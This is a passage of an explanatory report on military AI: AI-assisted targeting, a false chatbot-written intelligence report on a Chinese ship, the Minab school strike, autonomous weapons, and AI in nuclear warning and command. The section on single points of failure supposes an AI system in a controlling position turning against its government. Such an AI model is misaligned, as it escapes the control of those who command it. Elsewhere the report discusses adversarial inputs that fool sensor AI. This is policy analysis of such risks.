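| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 36 seconds |

To keep the full half hour at 5,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need more than 300 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

The actual pressure in Iran is harder to estimate, because planners had prepared many targets long before the war. Published figures mostly measure how fast the military can produce a target, not how long people spend questioning it. People involved in a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the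 first days of the war and warned that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

Striking more targets can also increase the number of mistakes even when accuracy improves. If one target in 500 is wrong and a force strikes 100 a day, it makes one mistake every five days. If better software halves the error rate but the force strikes 5,000 a day, it makes five mistakes every day. Part of Maven's purpose is to find new targets as they appear, and US forces had struck about 7,800 targets in Iran by late March. If the list of targets were instead fixed, speed would only get through it sooner, and the better software would halve the total number of mistakes.

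### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI.

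Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on open sources and on classified signals intelligence held in government databases, and it got the cargo wrong. Before sending the result out, the analyst had AI rewrite it in the standard format for intelligence reports.

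The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation, and then learned that AI had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with this discovery, but CNN identifies the analyst as the person who wrote the report.

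The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A claim that readers would recognize as a chatbot's in a chat window looks, in the usual format of an intelligence report, as though a trained person has weighed the sources, even though the formatting added no new check. The mixture of sources could also mislead, because a reader who sees secret intercepts in a report may assume that they support its conclusion when the model supplied the connection itself.

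All of this rests on four people whom CNN did not name. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) cites a defence official who said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. A former senior official suggested that this makes little difference, describing the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

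One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Someone close to the case could know that the intelligence was false, but the claim about war is a guess about what China would have done. A war would have required US troops to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating. Still, the incident comes closer to a catastrophe than the air-defence shootings over Iraq and the Red Sea, because the mistake would have affected another nuclear power. It also required very little automation, since people made every decision after the chatbot's answer.

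### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Two US cruise missiles hit the school on the first day of the war. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, 123 of them children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Klare puts the number at over 170.

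The Guard still used the base next door. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which The Decoder summarises. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

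According to the preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026), officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to the staff cuts. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

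A strike based on a bad record can still be unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

No official finding has established that AI contributed. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

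The most direct evidence comes from people involved in the internal review. They told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign had instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and build huge target lists before a war, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

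These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven may then have passed it on as a recommendation. An officer compiling the list by hand would have found the same label, so the software probably did not create the error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI made people less likely to question the label, an effect known as automation bias. Showing this would require evidence of how the same staff would have treated a list made by hand. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, automation bias could still have contributed, because a person can approve a bad recommendation.

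### The case for faster targeting

US officials argue that they cannot afford to fall behind, in case they have to fight China or another enemy that could stay ahead of them. Adversaries are trying to use AI for intelligence too. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to collect information on US naval forces. According to Schuler, the actor had built software to identify and track naval positions from public information, and had gathered ship and aircraft transponder identifiers. The US side sees this as misuse, though the work closely resembles what US analysts do with their own tools.

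The argument for speed is strongest for targets that move. A missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, or may fire before a slow review is finished. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so another day of checking would not have let the target escape. The analyst's note was already in a computer system long before the war. Commanders can vet fixed sites in the months before a war, even if they want to hit many of them at once on the first day, before the enemy can disperse.

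The ship was moving, and officials may have worried that it would reach port, but there was time for the final check, which took place before anyone boarded. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In this case, the chatbot saved the analyst time at a stage where slower work might have exposed the mistake.

The military's targeting system was already flawed before AI arrived. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Lawfare argues that AI magnifies old sources of error as well as adding new ones, and that the military already has the means to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional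 commitment to use them.

Manson also questions how much the number of targets matters. Russia misjudged Ukraine's will to fight in 2022, and striking more targets would not have corrected that mistake. A headquarters that measures progress by the number of strikes can easily overlook questions such as whether the enemy is willing to keep fighting.

The school strike is also one of the better arguments for using more AI. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The school was easy to find online, so this check might well have caught it, and software could run it on thousands of sites. Public maps would also be independent of the military database. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence,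 according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Whether this helps will depend partly on how officials respond to the software's warnings. If CNN's sources are right, officials went ahead with the strike on Minab after the targeting platform had warned them about old intelligence.

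## Autonomous weapons and threats to nuclear forces

Maven recommends targets, but an officer has to approve each strike. A fully autonomous weapon needs no such approval once somebody has switched it on. Many weapons fall in between, with software handling some parts of an attack and people handling the rest.

### Functions and fielded systems

Software can perform five functions in a drone sent to destroy an enemy radar. It can navigate, holding a course without a pilot and comparing the ground below with a stored map if the enemy jams satellite signals. It can search an area for anything that looks or transmits like a radar, and identify whether a particular signal comes from an enemy radar. It can engage, which for this drone means diving and exploding. If thirty drones fly together, software can also coordinate them so that they do not all hit the same radar. Few people object to automatic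 navigation. Identification and engagement cause most of the controversy because mistakes there can kill people. Coordination gets less attention, although it determines how many weapons one person can use at once.

Weapons that find and attack narrow classes of targets on their own have existed for decades. Dozens of countries have ships with close-in weapon systems, guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and attacks radars. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. Missiles in flight and military radars are fairly easy to tell from anything civilian, but some newer drones look for people and vehicles, which are harder to identify as military. In 2021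 a UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own.

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence on autonomous weapons. Both armies jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses the video link just before the drone reaches its target. To get around this, the pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. Under the American categories, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. It is much harder to establish whether either side has let drones choose their own targets, because one drone may have both modes and its wreckage rarely shows which one was on. Maas and colleagues noted that drones capable of full autonomy had reportedly flown in the 2022 invasion, but that it was difficult to confirm whether any had fought in that mode.

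The United States is now reorganising its forces around such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, due to start work by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap drones. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets directed from a single crewed jet. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country has fully autonomous lethal weapons or is developing them.

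### The American rule and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody has to control the weapon manually, and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use it. An officer could send a hundred drones over a valley to destroy any tank they find and still comply with the directive, provided that the attack was lawful and the drones had passed their reviews.

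The directive is stricter about testing. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. If machine learning changes how the weapon works, the military has to test it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need". Since the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver.

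The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. News outlets had not widely reported a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the known rule. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American and allied troops if a rapid update shortened testing or limited human judgment.

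A directive is easy to change because the department that must follow it also writes it. As of June, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also require human judgment, without specifying what that involves.

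International rules are further away. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum that works by consensus, so one government can block a result. By March 2026 they had not agreed on a definition. About 30 countries have called for a ban. According to The Cove, 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 in favour of "meaningful human control". The United States does not support a ban, arguing that automated targeting can be more accurate and so spare civilians. It has promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

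### Mass attack by swarms

Some campaigners now describe swarms of lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues assessed whether such swarms could kill at least one million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They concluded that this is unlikely in the near term.

Their discussion of cost starts from Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a small anti-personnel drone could cost as little as $100. Aguirre assumes that half of the drones kill someone and that delivery doubles the price:

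Cost = (deaths ÷ 0.5) × $100 × 2

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, and a million deaths would take 2 million drones and $400 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, so a state that already has nuclear weapons would save little or nothing by switching to drones. A state without nuclear weapons might still be interested in drones, because they require no fissile material.

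The chapter also points to limited supply, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That argument is now much weaker, since Ukraine alone builds millions of drones a year. But the war in Ukraine also casts doubt on Aguirre's success rate of one death for every two drones. Both armies have used enormous numbers of drones against soldiers who dig in, hang nets and jam signals, and the rate has been far lower. If one drone in 20 killed somebody and each cost $500, a million deaths would take 20 million drones and $10 billion.

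A rich state could afford even that. Delivery is a bigger obstacle, because many small drones can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres. The attacker would have to bring millions of them close to cities in several regions before anyone noticed. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group would find it hard even to prepare an attack on this scale undetected.

Attackers could get around some of these limits. Larger drones could carry bombs that kill dozens of people each, but the supply of bombs would then limit the attack. Drones could also spread a biological agent or attack nuclear power stations, and the death toll would then depend mainly on the agent or the reactor. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research. Delivery would be far easier in those cases, because a government attacking its own population already controls the territory and faces no air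 defences.

The conclusion also depends on the threshold for a catastrophe. Zachary Kallenborn, whom the chapter quotes, expects that swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though less than most other nuclear weapons. Such an attack on a single city would fall well short of a threshold of a million deaths across several regions, but it could still be a catastrophe by the CNAS definition, which sets no minimum death toll.

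### Machines reacting to machines

A catastrophe could also begin without anyone intending to kill on a large scale. If two armies allow their weapons to return fire automatically, a small incident could grow before either commander understands it. For example, armed drones on both sides of a border might be programmed to answer every shot with two. If a fault causes one drone to fire and each answer takes two seconds, the tenth answer comes after 20 seconds and consists of 1,024 shots. By comparison, the order to cease fire on USS Gettysburg took almost five minutes.

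Escalation between autonomous weapons is usually compared with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they largely recovered the same afternoon. A five-second pause imposed by a futures exchange on trading in one market helped to stop the fall, but nobody has the authority to impose a pause on two opposing armies.

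Real weapons would run out of ammunition, so such a spiral could not continue indefinitely. Ships have carried automatic guns for decades without setting one off, partly because these guns fire only at objects approaching the ship. The danger is greater if a weapon is also allowed to attack the place a shot came from. The directive's limits on time and area would help, but they apply only to one side's weapons. Testers can check how their own system behaves against an imagined opponent, but they are unlikely to have the real opponent's software, so the two systems may first interact in a crisis.

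A fast exchange of conventional fire can become a nuclear crisis because the same equipment often serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer call this entanglement in a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack. A drone that destroys an Iskander to protect nearby troops may also have destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the term "inadvertent escalation" for cases in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to.

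The danger depends on how quickly a state can launch. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to fire within minutes, whereas China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. In every case, leaders, not the drones, would have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, with less time and worse information than they would like. No known battle has followed this path, so the argument relies on reasoning about the mechanism and on analogies such as the flash crash.

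### The hunt for submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can still retaliate after an attack. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and tried to stay ahead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that as this lead shrank, states adopted a policy of secure second strike, which means being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. To protect this ability, they put missiles on submarines and trucks, which can move and hide. A counterforce attack targets these weapons and the systems that command them, rather than cities.

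Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI could make counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's nuclear forces, more effective even if the attacker doesn't use AI in its own nuclear weapons. Software can search satellite images and sensor data for hidden launchers, and autonomous drones can watch an area for longer than crewed aircraft. Precision weapons can then strike what they find. A government may fear losing its missiles this way even if its rival lacks the ability to destroy them, and that fear gives it a reason to fire first in a crisis. The side with the better sensors may also become more willing to attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

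Finding one launcher does not remove the threat of retaliation, since the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. If the chance of destroying each launcher is the same and each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all of them is that probability multiplied by itself once for every launcher:

| Hidden launchers | All destroyed, if each attempt succeeds 90% of the time | All destroyed, if each attempt succeeds 99% of the time |
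|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent success rate against each of 100 launchers is still more likely than not to face retaliation. This fits SIPRI's judgment that large and varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. The calculation can mislead, though, because it treats each attempt as independent, and the launchers' failures to stay hidden may be correlated. If every launcher in a fleet gives off the same faint radio signal, a rival that learns to recognise it can detect the whole fleet at once.

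The attacker also has to know where the launchers are at the moment of impact. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's half-hour flight could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, so a single satellite picture is of little use. The attacker needs to track the truck or redirect the missile in flight. Drones that stay overhead could track the truck if they survived the enemy's air defences.

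Submarines are harder to find. Even at 9 kilometres an hour, a submarine can travel more than 200 kilometres in a day. Sea water blocks radio waves and light over most useful distances, so hunters rely heavily on sound. AI may be able to pick out a quiet submarine from a noisy recording, but only if a microphone is close enough to record it. Covering an ocean would take a vast number of sensors, and underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating. Autonomy can also help the side trying to stay hidden. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate by itself once deployed.

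Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bases for strategic bombers and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia and hit bombers parked in the open. These attacks show that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear power's forces with cheap drones. They provide little evidence about tracking hidden missiles, because airfields and radars stay in one place. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its submarines and land-based missiles were intact. Pakistan or North Korea might have less reason to wait before using nuclear weapons after a similar loss.

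States can also respond long before any crisis by building more nuclear weapons, keeping them on higher alert or widening the conditions for using them. They may do so even if the tracking does not work. Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. According to SIPRI, worry about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

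An agreement to limit the tracking itself would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside although a treaty banned only the first. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system can do, so a government could not easily prove to a rival that its software cannot find submarines.

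### Command with a single point of failure

Autonomous weapons also change how the army that owns them works internally. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones, so that "take this island" eventually becomes "steer this ship to these coordinates". The system depends on obedience, but people at every level can question an order, delay it or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top does not automatically reach every soldier.

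Replacing those people with software that always obeys removes this protection. Torges sees the first stage in aircraft like the Air Force's uncrewed jets, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. At the next stage, a lead drone receives a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides the work among the others. If the process continued, one person could direct the whole force. The danger starts well before that point, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. A hacker could take over one of these controlling positions, an insider could use one for a coup, or an AI system that occupies one could make a disastrous mistake or turn against the government.

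States already face a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which put overwhelming force under the control of a handful of people. Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from them:

- Integrity of command makes sure that weapons act only on genuine orders, for example by requiring a cryptographic code.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one position can reach, and avoids a weakness that all the weapons share.
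- Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one person to commit the force or by allowing refusal further down on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, because both protect their control. Soundness restricts commanders and usually requires their agreement, so Torges expects resistance. Commanders will also notice the drawbacks of containment, since ten drone fleets with different software and separate controls are harder to hijack together but more expensive and less well coordinated than a single fleet.

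People can overrate human refusal as a safeguard. Soldiers have taken part in coups and carried out atrocities, and the crew of USS Gettysburg failed to challenge a mistaken order to fire. Software could in principle refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts. But someone has to program that refusal, and a person who controls the software may be able to remove it. A coup leader who relies on human soldiers, by contrast, has to persuade many of them and cannot be sure they will obey until they act.

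### The dispute with Anthropic

A software supplier could also refuse. Claude's developer, Anthropic, tried to set such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions.

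The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions, according to Pentagon officials. By February two remained, which barred the military from using the company's products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without ultimate human oversight. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles, and that such decisions belong to government officials. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to yield, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products from military use.

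Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether the law is enough. American policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to use a model only lawfully would not rule them out. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive, whereas Anthropic's condition would have added a limit that the department could not lift alone. From the Pentagon's point of view, an unelected supplier with that power could interfere with a system in the middle of a war. In Torges's terms, Anthropic was offering a check on the soundness of command, but the Pentagon could answer that an outside firm able to block its weapons would itself threaten the integrity of command.

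In the June memorandum, the White House sided with the Pentagon. It instructed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that observers largely regard the rule on ending contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

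By August 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's model in almost all the military systems that had used it, including Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Other developers supplied the replacements, so the refusal did little to limit what the military could do. It also had little effect on the drones in Ukraine, whose steering software does not need a large language model.

The break was still incomplete. In July the Air Force had told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to wait and warned that the instructions could change again depending on the outcome of litigation. Pentagon officials called the pause temporary. Meanwhile the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones.

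## Nuclear early warning, command and communications

A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has to show leaders whether the report is true and then carry out their decision. The system must launch missiles when the leader orders it, even if the capital is in ruins, and must never launch them otherwise. These requirements conflict because changes that make one kind of failure rarer can easily make the other more likely.

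### From detection to order

The United States has published more about its procedures than most other nuclear powers. Its satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect a missile once it rises above their horizon, roughly ten minutes after launch if it comes from Russia. Heat sensors and radars work on different principles, so an event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Officers therefore look for a signal from both before they treat an attack as confirmed, a practice called dual phenomenology.

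Before the radars have detected anything, officers at a warning centre check whether the sensors are working and whether the launch could be a missile test or a satellite on its way to orbit. They then state how confident they are that the country is under attack. If they cannot dismiss the warning, senior commanders join a call, which the president may later join. The commanders describe the attack and present options for a response, most of which planners prepared long before.

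According to Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), only the US president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The president gives the order with a code that proves his or her identity. This authentication keeps out impostors, but it doesn't prevent a real president from ordering a launch because of a false warning. Officers then send a short coded message to the launch crews by several routes, including satellites, aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. The crews check the message against their own codes, and no one can launch alone.

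A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, but one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 12. The other figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Minutes | Satellite warning only | Waiting for radar | Submarine close to the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Detection and assessment | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Assembling the conference | 4 | 4 | 4 |
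| Authentication, transmission and launch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 17 | 11 | None |

The deadline matters only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. American submarines at sea would survive, so the president could instead wait for the warheads to land and then retaliate. A country willing to wait until after an attack to retaliate can spend far longer checking a warning.

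China and India are closer to that position. Both have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, although India reserves the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. In India, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and a second council under the national security adviser supplies information and carries out the orders. In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission. Research that Saalman cites suggests the commission's orders would probably go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns. But China is thought to be building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, and its arms control white paper of November 2025 lists "rapid response" among the abilities China wants for its nuclear forces. Better warning would let China launch before a strike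 landed, and its leaders would then face the same deadline.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens in several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's flying command post took off without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

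On 3 June 1980, a screen at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and soon many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, screens elsewhere did not match, and the sensors had detected nothing, so officers concluded that the equipment was faulty. The communications system constantly sent test messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and a failing chip that cost less than a dollar had been turning some of the zeros into twos.

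The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the error was in a sensor. A satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, probably because sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false before Soviet radars could have detected any missiles. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and flawed.

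Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once if Petrov had passed on the warning. The leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation. None of the three alarms led a national leader to consider a launch order, so they are better evidence of how often warning systems go wrong than of how close the world came to war.

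In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the errors arose between the sensors and the screens, and people exposed them by checking the sensor data directly. The remedies were ordinary engineering, such as separating tests from live operations and adding error checks to messages. Petrov could not check the sensor data in this way, so he relied on an assumption about how a war would begin. That assumption would have misled him if an attacker had opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

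### What is in use and what is planned

There is little public evidence of AI in nuclear early warning, command and communications. Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that work on nuclear systems had continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

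Saalman's survey, published in February, covers China, India and the United States in more detail. The table combines its findings with Scharre and Depp's example.

| Step | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Research since 2015 on combining radar data with deep learning; reported work on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons | No nuclear use disclosed | No warning sensor listed |
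| Assessment | Proposed by scholars | Debated by retired officers and academics | Planned, to speed up human decisions |
| Conference with the leader | Nothing listed | Nothing listed | Voice conferencing listed as a potential use |
| Transmission | AI ordered in 2020 to detect cyber threats, not specifically on nuclear networks | Nothing listed | Radios and terminals listed as potential uses; AI for cybersecurity under way |

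The survey lists no AI for authentication in any of the three countries, and no government has announced that AI will make the decision itself.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, described the American plan for assessment to the Senate in March 2025. He said the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that the architecture contained little AI at the time.

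Many other entries are less certain. The American items marked as potential come from an Air Force nuclear centre's list of focus areas where AI could be added. Saalman often infers that a system uses AI from what it would need to work well. For example, she considers the B-2 bomber likely to use AI because it needs similar abilities to the B-52, which shows signs of using AI for maintenance, planning and communications. The survey is therefore more useful for deciding where inspectors should look than for establishing what is installed.

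The land-based Minuteman III missile follows its programmed guidance and does not learn. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident. American weapons laboratories use AI, and OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models. That work covers research and the security of nuclear materials, not missile launches.

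India is the hardest to assess. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. However, she interviewed them in 2018, and India has since made a public statement on human control.

### Where each use could break

Developers of a warning model would have plenty of data on missile tests and space launches but none on a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to invent the attack data. If almost every Russian launch in the training data came from a known test range at a time Russia had announced, the model might learn to treat the location as the sign of a harmless launch and give little weight to the flight path. It could then raise an alarm over a test from an unfamiliar site, or classify an attack from a familiar one as harmless. Schwartz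 and Horowitz add that machine learning is more opaque than software with fixed rules, which makes such a flaw harder to find.

An enemy could also fool the sensors deliberately. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised by Saalman, considers how a state could protect its missiles from AI-assisted reconnaissance. Its suggestions include attacking the enemy's detection devices, deceiving the enemy, and using adversarial networks, a form of AI that can generate misleading inputs for other AI. These measures are meant to be defensive, but if the rival's software also searches the same images for signs of an impending attack, a manipulated image could accidentally set off a false alarm. A terrorist group or a third country might want that result. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could use automated nuclear systems to try to start a war between their enemies.

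The check between satellites and radars is easy to weaken by accident. If a program merges their data into a single picture with one confidence score, the officer no longer compares two displays, and an error in the program affects everything she sees. Separate programs can also lose their independence. If the satellite software sends the radar software a location to search and an expected signal strength, the radar software may accept a flicker of noise that it would otherwise have rejected. As in the earlier false-alarm calculation, even a rare shared cause of false alarms would make a double alarm much less trustworthy.

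Officers in 1979 and 1980 could check warnings against the raw sensor data. If a later system discards that data, or if nobody on the shift knows how to read it, officers cannot make that check. Automation bias adds to the danger, because an officer in Petrov's position might trust a system that had been right for years.

At the conference, software could influence a decision without making it. Suppose a program ranked responses by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Launching at once would score well, because the enemy's remaining missiles would still be in their silos. Waiting for radar confirmation would score zero, although it may be the best choice if the warning is doubtful. A president who saw only the top three options might never learn that waiting was possible. Military planners already frame options this way, but staff can argue with them and a president can ask what they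 left out. Staff and the president are less likely to question a program's ranking when it arrives with four minutes left to decide.

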